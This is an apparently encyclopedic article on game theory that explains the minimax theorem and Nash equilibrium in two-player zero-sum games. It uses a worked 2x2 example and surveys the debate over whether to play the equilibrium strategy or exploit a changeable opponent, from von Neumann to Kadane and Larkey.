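# Is the Nash equilibrium strategy the right choice in two-player zero-sum games when the opponent can change?

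## Zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium and the guaranteed payoff

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Rock paper scissors is an example, and so is two-player poker with no house fee. For these games, game theorists usually recommend playing a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither player could do better by switching if the other doesn't.

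Nash equilibrium is defined by holding the opponent's strategy fixed, but real opponents make mistakes, notice patterns and adapt. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average payoff against every possible opponent, including one who changes. People who disagree about how to play against a changeable opponent mostly disagree about how much that guarantee is worth and what a player should give up to keep it.

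### A two-by-two game

In this example, each player has two actions. The row player picks T (top) or B (bottom), and at the same time the column player picks L (left) or R (right). The column player then pays the row player the amount in the matching cell. If the amount is negative, the row player pays the column player instead.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 |

A table like this is called a payoff matrix. Each cell needs only one number, the row player's payoff, because the column player's payoff is that number with the sign reversed.

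Neither row is safe by itself, because T loses 1 against R, and B loses 1 against L. Guessing the opponent's choice does not help much either. A row player who expects L will choose T, but a column player who foresees T will choose R. The row player's best reply to R is B, and the column player's best reply to B is L again. Holzman, in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, describes the same "vicious cycle" in a similar game and credits the French mathematician Émile Borel as probably the first to see how randomizing affects it.

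A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's available actions. Suppose the row player chooses T with probability p. The expected payoff is then 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if the column player picks L, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if the column player picks R. The lower of these is the strategy's floor, its lowest expected payoff against any opponent. Raising p improves the payoff against L and worsens it against R, so the floor is highest where the two payoffs are equal. Setting 3p − 1 equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 2/5 and a floor of 0.2.

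The column player can run the same calculation. If q is the probability of L, then T earns the row player 3q − 1 and B earns 1 − 2q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 2/5, where both are again 0.2. So the row player can guarantee an average of 0.2, and the column player can hold the row player to 0.2. That number is the value of the game. Multiplying out all four cells gives a formula that contains the whole game:

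expected payoff to the row player = 0.2 + 5(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4)

When p is 0.4, the product is zero for any q, so the equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0.2 against L, R and every mixture of them.

If the column player picks L 60% of the time, T earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, while B earns −0.2. Playing T every time is therefore the best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. The equilibrium mix still earns 0.2, a quarter of what T earns. But always playing T can earn as little as −1. The usual measure of this risk is exploitability, which Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) define in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* as the gap between the value of the game and a strategy's worst-case payoff.

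| Row player's strategy | Against L | Against R | Against 60% L | Floor | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always T | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Always B | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 1.2 |
| T half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| T with probability 2/5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The column player who favors L is exploitable too, by 0.6, since the best reply takes 0.8 where the value is 0.2.

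An equilibrium strategy can earn more than the value of the game. If we add a third column that gives the row player 1 in both rows, the old equilibrium remains, because a sensible column player never chooses the new column. If the column player does choose it, the equilibrium player gets 1 instead of 0.2. The equilibrium player benefits from errors like this without having to notice anything about the opponent. The 60% player's error is different, because the row player gains nothing from it without departing from equilibrium to exploit it.

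### The minimax theorem

In the small game, the row player's best guarantee and the column player's best guarantee are the same number. This is true of every finite two-player zero-sum game, a result known as the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) first proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*.

He got there by supposing that someone cheats. As Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, reconstructs the argument, von Neumann imagined that the second player knew the first player's choice, against the rules of the game. That opponent would pick whatever reply hurt most, and the first player's best course would be the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. The resulting number is the max-min. Turning the players around gives the min-max, the lowest ceiling the second player can impose. The max-min can never exceed the min-max, but with unmixed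 actions the two can lie far apart: in the running game they are −1 and 1. Von Neumann's step was to let the players choose probabilities, after which the gap closes. Write E(r, c) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mix r and the column player the mix c. The theorem is then

max over r of [min over c of E(r, c)] = min over c of [max over r of E(r, c)]

The left side is the row player's payoff when the row player announces a mix first and the column player replies. The right side is the row player's payoff when the column player announces first. Since the two are equal, a player who uses an optimal mix in a finite zero-sum game loses nothing if the opponent knows the mix.

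The 1928 proof is hard going. It establishes a saddle point, a pair of choices at which neither player can improve, for a class of functions wider than games need. Kjeldsen argues that von Neumann had not yet seen the theorem's links to linear inequalities or to fixed points, and that the link to inequalities first appears in print in his 1937 paper on an expanding economy. The standard short proof came later, by way of linear programming, the technique of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets it out along these lines:

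1. The row player looks for a mix r and a number u, with u as large as possible, such that r earns at least u against every column. Checking the single columns is enough, since a mixture of columns only averages their results.
2. The column player looks for a mix c and a number v, with v as small as possible, such that no row earns more than v against c.
3. Any r and u that meet the row player's conditions, and any c and v that meet the column player's, satisfy u ≤ E(r, c) ≤ v. So no guarantee can exceed any ceiling.
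4. These two problems are duals, which means that each consists of the other's constraints and variables with their roles exchanged. By the strong duality theorem, dual problems have the same optimum whenever both have a feasible solution. Both do here: take any mix at all and let u or v be its worst result. Hence the best u equals the best v.

In the running game, the row player's constraints are u ≤ 3p − 1 and u ≤ 1 − 2p. Adding 2/5 of the first inequality to 3/5 of the second cancels p and gives u ≤ 1/5, so no mix can guarantee more than 0.2. The weights 2/5 and 3/5 are the probabilities in the column player's equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's equilibrium strategy provides the weights for proving that the row player cannot guarantee more than the equilibrium payoff.

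This proof relies mainly on the strong duality theorem, which is usually proved with the Lemma of Farkas. The lemma says that either a system of linear inequalities has a solution, or some weighted combination of them produces a contradiction. If the gap between u and v could not close, the lemma would give weights that either contradict step 3 or make one of the problems unbounded. The problem can't be unbounded because the other one has a feasible solution. Textbooks often call duality and the minimax theorem equivalent, but von Stengel objects that the classic derivation of duality from minimax, by the linear programming pioneer George Dantzig, is incomplete and needed a later repair. The proof here derives minimax from duality, and that direction is sound.

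The lecture notes *6.891 Games, Decision, and Computation* (Daskalakis, 2015) use an invented election game in which two candidates each choose a campaign strategy as if they had to announce it in advance. Each assumes the worst instead of trying to predict what the other will do. One candidate arrives at probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, the other at 2/7 and 5/7. Somewhat surprisingly, these strategies are best responses to each other, with a payoff of 1/7 to the first candidate. Strategies chosen for the worst case are best responses to each other in zero-sum games, but generally not in other games.

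### Nash's existence proof

Nash wanted a solution for games with any number of players and any payoffs, including games where one player's loss need not be another's gain. Worst-case reasoning makes little sense in such games, because the other players may not want to hurt anyone. He kept the idea of mutual best responses but dropped the guaranteed payoff. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium point as one where no player could earn more by changing to another mixed strategy while everyone else's strategy is "held fixed".

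Nash proved twice that every finite game has an equilibrium. The earlier proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), is about a page long. It treats a complete set of mixed strategies, one per player, as a single point in space. One point "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. The proof maps each point to the set of points that counter it. Each such set is convex because any mixture of best responses is also a best response. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit, which means the map has a closed graph. Shizuo Kakutani proved that a map with these properties has a fixed point, a point that belongs to its own image. Here, a fixed point is a set of strategies that counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

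The running game shows why the best-response map must use sets rather than single replies. The row player's best response is T when q is above 0.4 and B when q is below 0.4. At q = 0.4, every mix of T and B does equally well, so the best response is the set of all mixes. The column player's best response switches in the same way at p = 0.4. The two response maps therefore meet only at p = q = 0.4.

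For the 1951 proof Nash replaced best responses with a smooth adjustment, so that he could use the simpler fixed-point theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, which covers ordinary continuous functions. For each action, compute the gain a player would make by switching to it while the others keep their strategies, and count a loss as zero. Then revise the player's probabilities by the rule

new probability = (old probability + gain from that action) / (1 + sum of the player's gains)

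For example, if the players in the running game start at T and L, the row player earns 2 and gains nothing by moving to B. The column player loses 2 and would win 1 by moving to R, a gain of 3. The rule keeps the row player at T and moves the column player to a mix of L with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4.

The rule is continuous and turns mixed strategies into mixed strategies, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some point unchanged. Among the actions a player uses at that point, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If another of the player's actions had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the zero-gain action would lose probability, which would change the point. Therefore no player can gain by switching to another action, and the point is an equilibrium.

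The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to find one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that following the adjustment rule step by step need not end at an equilibrium, and they prove a similar failure for a much broader class of adjustment processes. For two-player zero-sum games, the linear programs above do find an equilibrium. Nash observed that for these games, the existence of an equilibrium point is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

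### Games without a value

All of these proofs assume finitely many actions. This makes the set of mixed strategies closed and bounded, so players can achieve the best guarantee and not merely approach it. It also makes the payoff a continuous function of the probabilities. Either property can fail with infinitely many actions. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. For any mix one player chooses, the other can name a number so large that it almost always wins, so no mix guarantees anything better than near-certain defeat.

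Irving Glicksberg showed in 1952 that a game with infinitely many actions still has a value in mixed strategies if each player's actions form a compact set, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 with the endpoints included, and the payoff varies continuously with both choices. The payoff can also jump, provided that all its jumps favor the same player.

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that falls just outside this condition. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) restate it in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*. The maximizer picks a number x from 0 to 1, and the minimizer picks y from the same range. The maximizer loses 1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, and wins 1 if y is below x or above it by more than 1/2. If y equals x or x + 1/2, the payoff is 0. The maximizer's best guarantee is 1/3, which comes from choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The minimizer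 can hold the maximizer to 3/7 and no lower, by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

There is no settled answer between 1/3 and 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart interpret the two figures as the results of two sequential games. The maximizer expects 1/3 when revealing a mix first and 3/7 when replying to the minimizer's mix. Revealing the mix first therefore lowers the maximizer's expected payoff by about 0.095 a round. In finite games, this difference is zero by the minimax theorem.

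Aspect and Ewerhart rounded the choices to a finite grid, which guarantees that the game has a value, but that value can depend on the grid. With an even number of equal steps (four or more), the value is 2/5 however fine the grid, which lies between the two limits. With an odd number of steps, it is 3/7, 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one redraws the boundary, and 1/2 lies outside the original interval. The example can also be interpreted as a contest over two battlefields in which one side has a head start. Card and board games with a bounded number of moves avoid this problem because they are finite, so they always have a value.

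### The floor and interchangeable strategies

Given an equilibrium, the guarantee has a two-line proof. Let r\* and c\* be the row and column players' equilibrium strategies, and let v be the row player's payoff when both use them.

- The column player cannot gain by leaving c\*, so E(r\*, c) ≥ v for every column strategy c. The floor of r\* is therefore v.
- The row player cannot gain by leaving r\*, so E(r, c\*) ≤ v for every row strategy r. No other strategy has a higher floor.

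The guaranteed payoff depends on the game being zero-sum. If the row player keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the column player cannot gain by deviating from equilibrium. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the deviation cannot lower the row player's payoff. This inference does not hold when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, and an opponent's mistake can then badly hurt both players.

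The argument does not depend on why the column player chose c. Holzman stresses that the guarantee needs no assumption about the opponent's behavior and holds even if the opponent discovers the probabilities. It also holds over many rounds if the row player draws afresh from r\* each time. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, and whatever the column player learned from them, the row player's expected payoff in the next round is at least v, so the expected total over n rounds is at least nv.

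The guarantee holds only on average, so a player who expects 0.2 a round can still lose 1 in the next round and in several after it. It also requires that the actual payoffs match the matrix. The column player may know the mix but must not see each draw before choosing. If they could, they would answer T with R and B with L, and the row player would lose 1 every round.

When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the players can choose their strategies from different ones and still be in equilibrium. Every equilibrium gives the row player the same payoff v, every equilibrium strategy of the row player guarantees at least v, and every equilibrium strategy of the column player concedes at most v. Any pairing of these strategies therefore pays exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is also an equilibrium. Daskalakis labels this result "Anything Goes". If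 the running game had a third row that paid 0.2 in both columns, the row player could use that row, the old mix of T and B, or any mixture of the two, and would guarantee 0.2 in each case.

Nash gave a small game in which this fails. Two players each choose between two actions. If they match, both receive 1, and if they do not, both lose 10. Matching on the first action is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the second, but if the players follow different equilibria, both lose 10. Each player's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees only −10. For this reason, as Cloud and colleagues note, the word "equilibrium" should normally describe only a whole collection of strategies, one per player. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are interchangeable, so it makes sense to speak of *an equilibrium strategy* that a single player can adopt without coordinating with anyone. All such strategies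 in a given game guarantee the same payoff, although they can differ in how much they gain from an opponent's errors.

### What it means to hold the opponent fixed

Nash's phrase "held fixed" describes a comparison at a single pair of strategies. One player's strategy is changed while the other's stays the same, to see whether the first player's payoff rises. This doesn't predict that the opponent will keep playing the same way, and the definition includes nothing about time, memory or observation. When a game is played more than once, or the players can learn about each other, the opponent's strategy can change in several ways.

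The mildest departure is an opponent who makes mistakes but doesn't react to what the row player does. Game theorists call such an opponent oblivious. One example is the column player who picks L 60% of the time. Another is a player whose habits drift from week to week for reasons unrelated to the row player's choices. Against the 60% player, T earns an average of 0.8 a round for as long as the habit lasts, and equilibrium play earns 0.6 less.

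An opponent may also learn. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player gives the best response to the average of what the other has done so far. If the row player settles on T, a column player who learns this way sees only T and answers with R from then on. The row player's payoff then falls from 0.8 to −1. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players follow this rule in a zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Players can therefore arrive at equilibrium frequencies without knowing the concept.

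Some opponents don't need a record because they can read the strategy directly, perhaps from a leaked plan or a copy of the program. This is a milder form of von Neumann's cheating opponent, since the column player knows the probabilities but not the draw. Every strategy then earns its floor, which is −1 for T and 0 for the even mix. The equilibrium strategy is the best choice against such an opponent because it earns 0.2.

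Last, an opponent may react, so that later play depends on what the row player does now. Such an opponent might be learning, retaliating after a loss, or following a fixed rule of imitation. The row player's choice then affects both this round's payoff and the opponent's future conduct, and Nash's comparison includes only the first. For example, if the row player knows that the column player uses fictitious play, the row player can predict each choice. The column player will choose L whenever T makes up less than 40% of the row player's past choices and R whenever it makes up more. The row player can answer L with T for 2 and R with B for 1. Each T raises T's share of past choices and each B lowers it, so the share stays near 40%. The row player therefore chooses T in two rounds out of five, just as in equilibrium, but earns (2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 1.4 a round, where independent draws from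 the equilibrium mix would earn 0.2. The same sequence would lose 1 every round against a column player who had worked out the timing.

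## The view that the equilibrium strategy is the right choice

The usual advice for two-player zero-sum games is to find an equilibrium strategy and keep to it, whoever the opponent is. The argument is that this strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, which a player can work out from the payoff matrix alone. This argument doesn't assume that opponents play perfectly.

### A guarantee without an opponent model

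Any attempt to earn more than the floor depends on a forecast of the opponent's play. In the running game, always playing T earns 0.8 a round against a column player who picks L 60% of the time, but loses 0.4 a round if the column player picks L only 20% of the time. The equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 a round against both. A row player who forecasts 60% could be wrong because the column player has changed habits since the row player last looked, or picked L for a while to lure the row player into playing T.

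An equilibrium player doesn't need to keep the mix secret. Economists study announced strategies with a model named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks a best response. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is whatever hurts the leader most, so a leader who announces a mix gets the lowest expected payoff that mix can yield. An equilibrium mix makes that payoff as high as possible, and the result is the value of the game. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the other player leads, so neither player gains by moving first or second.

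In most games, unlike two-player zero-sum games, it can matter who commits to a strategy first. A firm that commits to a large output before its rival chooses can profit by pushing the rival into producing less. The rival's best response helps the leader, which can't happen when one side's gain is the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, an opponent might study past play for years, obtain a copy of the player's program, or reason through several levels of reactions. As long as the random draws stay hidden, this can at best let the opponent respond to a known mix, which gives no advantage against the equilibrium mix.

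### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument

Proving that a strategy has the highest floor does not prove that a rational player must choose it. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern tried to prove this second claim in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In one of their arguments, the row player imagines moving first, with the column player seeing the move before replying. Choosing the highest floor is then ordinary maximization. But the players actually move at the same time, and in *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (2019), Brandl and Brandt quote the economist Michael Bacharach's verdict that "convincing reasons for A to assume that it obtains are missing", where A is the player who imagines going first.

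Their other argument, in section 17.8 of the book, doesn't depend on an order of moves. The row player can secure v, the value of the game, and the column player can prevent the row player from getting more. So it is rational for the row player to settle for v and play the strategy that secures it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought they had reached this conclusion without assuming that each player knows the other is rational.

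Every column player can hold the row player to 0.2, including the one who fails to because they pick L 60% of the time. So the ability to do this doesn't seem to show that a column player will. To conclude that, the row player has to believe something about the column player's competence, and the argument relies on this unstated belief.

Once stated, the belief makes the argument valid. Suppose the row player is sure of two things about the column player, whatever the row player does. The column player has accurate beliefs about the payoff that the strategy in use will bring. And the column player never uses one strategy while knowing that another would do better. Then:

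1. The column player knows that the equilibrium strategy c\* would concede at most v.
2. If the row player were getting more than v, the column player would know it, would know that c\* does better, and so would not be playing this way.
3. The row player therefore expects at most v from any strategy.
4. The row player's own equilibrium strategy r\* earns at least v.
5. So r\* is at least as good as anything else the row player could do.

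This conclusion still allows the row player to choose another strategy when certain that it will earn v. For example, T alone also earns 0.2 against a column player who picks L exactly 40% of the time. The larger problem is that the row player must believe the column player will have accurate beliefs whatever the row player does, even if the row player has just adopted a new mix. Against such an opponent, the row player is very nearly a Stackelberg leader. The argument doesn't cover the 60% player, who could do better but doesn't.

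### When both players know that both are rational

Common knowledge of rationality does not rule out any action in the running game. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The cycle of best replies described earlier gives a reason for each of the four actions, and nobody who reasons along it is irrational or thinks that anyone else is. An action is dominated if some other action beats it against everything the opponent might do. As Brandl and Brandt point out, common knowledge of rationality excludes only the actions that disappear when one repeatedly deletes dominated actions, and the running game has no dominated actions.

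Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, add a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs all come from one shared probability distribution, updated on whatever each has privately learned. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's only rational expectation is then the value, v. A rational row player always expects at least v, because r\* would earn that much against any belief about the column player. A rational column player likewise always expects to concede at most v. Under a common prior, both expectations have the same average, since they concern the same payments weighted by the same probabilities, so both players must always expect exactly v.

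The theorem depends on the common prior. Without it, the row player can choose T expecting to win 2, while the column player chooses R expecting to win 1. Both are rational, but their expectations can't both be right. A second reason the theorem doesn't apply to a player who has spotted an opponent's bad habit is that this player thinks the opponent is making a mistake.

Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) show that if each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects, then their expectations form a Nash equilibrium, even without a common prior. In this account, a mixed strategy describes one player's uncertainty about the other, and neither player has to randomize. The result is therefore a poor reason to play the equilibrium mix. A row player who expects L with probability 0.4 does equally well with any mix, so the reason to choose 2/5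 is the floor it guarantees on the expected payoff, not these expectations.

### Axioms for the value and for the strategy

Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, start from the gap in section 17.8, whose conclusion does not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms about rational choice under risk. They credit Edward McClennen with noticing this in 1976. To fill the gap, they consider someone who ranks whole payoff matrices by how much he or she would like to play them as the row player. Most of their axioms are standard conditions on such a ranking, for instance that it is complete and has no cycles.

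Under the new axiom, called strategic uncertainty aversion/appeal, replacing each of two columns with the same weighted average of the two never makes the row player worse off, and doing the same to two rows never makes the row player better off. This means that a player can't be hurt by limits on the opponent's choices or helped by limits on their own.

The axiom implies that the running game is worth exactly 0.2. Averaging the columns with weights 2/5 on L and 3/5 on R makes every cell 0.2. The new matrix is at least as good as the original, so the original is worth at most 0.2. Averaging the rows of the original matrix instead, with weights 2/5 on T and 3/5 on B, also makes every cell 0.2. This matrix is at most as good as the original, so the original is worth at least 0.2.

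A row player who is confident of facing 60% L would reject the axiom. To that player, the original game is worth 0.8. Averaging the columns half and half makes T yield 0.5 in both, and the game is then worth only 0.5. Restricting this opponent hurts the row player because the opponent was playing badly. So the axiom already assumes the caution it is meant to justify. Even for those who accept it, the result concerns what a game is worth, not how to play it. Hart and colleagues concede this in their closing remark: "we have not proved that 'rationality' implies playing maxmin strategies".

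Brandl and Brandt consider theories that recommend strategies to both players in every zero-sum game. They show that any theory meeting three conditions can recommend only maximin strategies, the ones with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. Under *consequentialism*, adding an exact duplicate of an action doesn't change the recommendations, except that a player may split the action's probability among the duplicates in any way. Under *consistency*, a theory that recommends the same pair of strategies in two games must also recommend that pair when a coin toss decides which game is played and the players have to choose before the toss. Under *rationality*, a theory never tells a player to play a dominated action with certainty.

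The running game shows how such mild conditions can be so restrictive. Suppose a theory recommended T to the row player and L to the column player. L is a bad reply to T, but it is not dominated, because it does better than R against B.

- Add a duplicate of T as a third row. By consequentialism, T and L are still acceptable recommendations.
- Make a second version of this matrix, in which the duplicate and B trade places. T and L are acceptable there too.
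- Toss a coin between the two versions. By consistency, T and L survive.

In the averaged game, T still gives the row player 2 against L and −1 against R. Each of the other two rows is half T and half B, so it gives 0.5 against L and 0 against R. The column player now does better with R against every row, so L is dominated. The theory still recommends L, which violates the rationality condition. The general proof uses more duplicates to bring any non-equilibrium recommendation into this form.

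The argument relies mostly on consistency, which depends on the opponent too, because it applies only if the recommendations to *both* players are the same in the two games being combined. Brandl and Brandt show that the condition cannot leave out the column player. Take a game in which the top row gives the row player 0 and 4 in the two columns and the bottom row gives 2 and 0, and another in which the top row gives 4 and 0 and the bottom row 0 and 2. In both, the row player's maximin strategy is to play top with probability 1/3, so a condition that considered only the row player would recommend the same strategy when a coin toss decides which game is played. But top then gives 2 on average in either column and bottom gives 1, so the row player should always play top. Consistency allows this because the column player's equilibrium strategies differ in the two games.

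Their theorem is therefore about a player who "ascribes the same properties to his opponent". It does not show that exploiting an opponent's habits is irrational, though it does exclude some crude rules for doing so. For example, a player who always best-responds as if the opponent chose evenly among the columns satisfies consistency and rationality but not consequentialism, because duplicating a column makes this player expect it twice as often.

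### The reluctant duelist

Daniel Ellsberg attacked the case for maximin in *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956). He thought the strategy was too defensive for most players. It suits someone who has been forced into a duel and wants only to lose as little as possible, but a player who enters willingly may want to win.

In a strictly zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, so a player can rely on it without believing that the opponent is clever or hostile. But this guarantee settles the choice only for a player who cares mainly about the worst case or has nothing else to go on. Bayesian critics such as Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey built a rival view on the point that a player may have good evidence about the opponent. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already put a similar limit on the theory in their 1957 textbook *Games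 and Decisions*, where they treated its advice as conditional on people wanting certain ends.

Anyone who must publish a strategy in advance, for opponents to study at leisure, is in the position of a reluctant duelist, even if they want to play.

### Aumann and Maschler's two objections

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler are often cited for a game in which the equilibrium strategy looks worse than a cautious one. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) gives a version with the same strategic structure. Each cell shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

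| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses a with probability 3/4 and the column player chooses a with probability 1/2. Their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. But they can guarantee these same payoffs with their maximin strategies, in which the row player chooses a with probability 1/2 and the column player chooses a with probability 1/4. The equilibrium strategies guarantee only 2 and 3, so players who use them risk a lower payoff without expecting a higher one. According to Ismail, the game theorist John Harsanyi recommended the maximin strategies in such games, while Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but leaned towards them too.

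Maximin also has problems here. Ismail adds a third action that always gives its user 0 and makes the other player lose a tiny amount if they choose a or b. Only this action now guarantees 0, so it becomes the maximin strategy, although a player who could expect 3 or 4 would not want it. The original equilibrium is still an equilibrium. The dispute continues, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) give new examples in which a player does better with maximin than with equilibrium play. None of these examples applies to zero-sum games, where the equilibrium strategies are the ones with the highest guaranteed payoff.

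Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, also raise a doubt that applies to zero-sum games. They accept minimax play when a matrix describes the game and each player chooses once, but question it in games played move by move, such as poker. Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, restates the doubt with a small card game. The first player sees a card that is high or low with equal chance, and either drops, which ends the hand at 0, or raises. After a raise, the second player can drop and pay 1, or call, which loses 3 if the card is high and wins 2 if it is low.

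In equilibrium, the first player raises with every high card and two-thirds of the low ones, and the second player calls a third of the time. If the first player follows this strategy, a raise means the card is high with probability 3/5, and the second player loses 1 on average by either calling or dropping. But if the first player raises only with high cards, the second player loses 5/3 on average by calling a third of the time, and exactly 1 by always dropping. So after a raise, dropping guarantees a smaller average loss than the equilibrium strategy does.

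The original guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average loss calculated before the deal. Against an opponent who raises only with high cards, the equilibrium strategy loses 5/3 in half the hands and nothing in the others, or 5/6 on average, and no opponent can make it lose more on average. A second player who always drops after a raise lets the first player win 1 per hand by raising every time. The objection does show that the guarantee covers only a plan for the whole hand, and that a player who looks for the safest move at each decision can do worse.

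Ponssard's game also lets the first player make a smaller raise, which the equilibrium strategy never uses. In equilibrium, the second player responds to this raise by calling between half and two-thirds of the time, often enough to make it unattractive. If the first player makes the mistake of raising small anyway, calling at that rate can no longer deter the raise in a one-off game, and the second player cannot use the theory to work out how likely the first player is to hold each card.

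### Hidden draws and the right units

The equilibrium strategy's guarantee depends on keeping the random draws hidden from the opponent. In the running game, if the column player sees a share s of the draws in advance, the row player's guarantee falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 1.2s. It reaches zero when the column player sees one draw in six, and −1 when the column player sees every draw.

The payoffs must also measure what the player cares about. Lipton (2009), in *When Min-Max is Wrong*, starts from matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. He adds two actions that let the row player raise the stakes from one cent to a million dollars, and he slightly reduces the row player's one-cent wins. The row player can then guarantee an average of zero only by playing for a million dollars every time and choosing heads or tails with a fair coin flip.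 Lipton would rather lose a fraction of a cent on average, and so would most people.

The standard reply is that the numbers in the matrix should be utilities, scaled so that the player wants the highest average. But a reader of Lipton's essay pointed out that a game can be zero-sum in money without being zero-sum in utility. If both players dislike losing $100,000 as much as they like winning $1,000,000, then both expect to be worse off for making a million-dollar coin-matching bet. A risk-averse player can still find a strategy that guarantees a minimum utility against any opponent, but that strategy may not be an equilibrium strategy, as in Aumann and Maschler's first example. For small stakes over many rounds, money and utility are close enough that this hardly matters.

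### Players with limited memory

Private randomness also limits a player with a small memory. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) models each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. Each player may choose a machine at random before the game, but the machines then run for infinitely many rounds without further randomness. Ben-Porath asks how much bigger the column player's machine must be to profit from the limits of the row player's.

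The column player's machine must be enormously bigger than the row player's to keep the row player's guarantee from approaching the value. If the row player's machine has n states and the column player's has a fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, the guarantee still approaches the value as n grows. The row player draws a list of n actions with the equilibrium probabilities, stores one action in each state, and repeats the list forever. Each time the list restarts, the column player's machine is in one of its own states. From any given state, the chance that the machine does well against the list shrinks exponentially with n, and n¹⁰ states are far too few to offset that.

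If the column player's machine is exponentially larger than the row player's, the row player gets only the payoff that can be guaranteed without randomizing, which is −1 in the running example. The larger machine can store a plan against every machine the row player could have chosen. It uses the opening rounds to identify the one it faces, or to narrow the possibilities to machines that play alike, and then plays the best reply to each action.

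*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that if both players have two actions, the column player needs roughly 2ⁿ states to be sure of predicting an n-state opponent whatever the payoffs are. For a 100-state opponent, that is about 10³⁰ states. The column player's ability to predict does not jump suddenly at that size. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, a column player with more than 2.001ⁿ states drives the row player's payoff to −1 as n grows, and one with about 1.999ⁿ states brings it close to −1. How well a column player with somewhat fewer states can predict was an open problem in 2008.

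Prediction also takes time. Neyman and Spencer cite an earlier result that in finite matches, an opponent with no memory limit can hold an n-state player to the payoff it can guarantee without mixing if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. Neyman conjectured that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than this, the n-state player still gets the value of the game.

Memory matters so much for these machines because they all make their random choices before play begins. A machine that can make a fresh private random draw every round needs only one state to keep the equilibrium strategy's full guarantee, however large the opponent's machine is.

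## The view that one should respond to one's beliefs about the opponent

In the running game, a player using the equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 a round without needing any opinion about the column player. But most people have an opinion about their opponent, either from watching that person play or from knowing how people usually play. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of a person's own confidence, think this opinion should determine the player's choice. They think a player should assign a probability to each of the opponent's actions, work out what each reply would earn on average, and choose the reply with the highest average.

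### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, contrast this view with the search for "solution concepts", rules such as Nash equilibrium that derive the players' choices from the payoffs. In the running game, a row player who believes the opponent will play L with probability q should choose T if q is above 0.4 and B if q is below it. The equilibrium mix is never better than both, since at exactly 0.4 all strategies have the same expected payoff. To a Bayesian, equilibrium is one possible forecast of the opponent's play, and even a player who believes that forecast has no reason to randomize.

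Kadane and Larkey thought that some of game theory's main distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum games and others, matter little on this view. Once the row player has assigned a probability to each column, the column player's payoffs no longer affect the row player's choice. Whether the game is repeated matters more than usual, since earlier rounds provide evidence. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* opens with a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern set subjective probability aside and insist on "probability as frequency in the long run".

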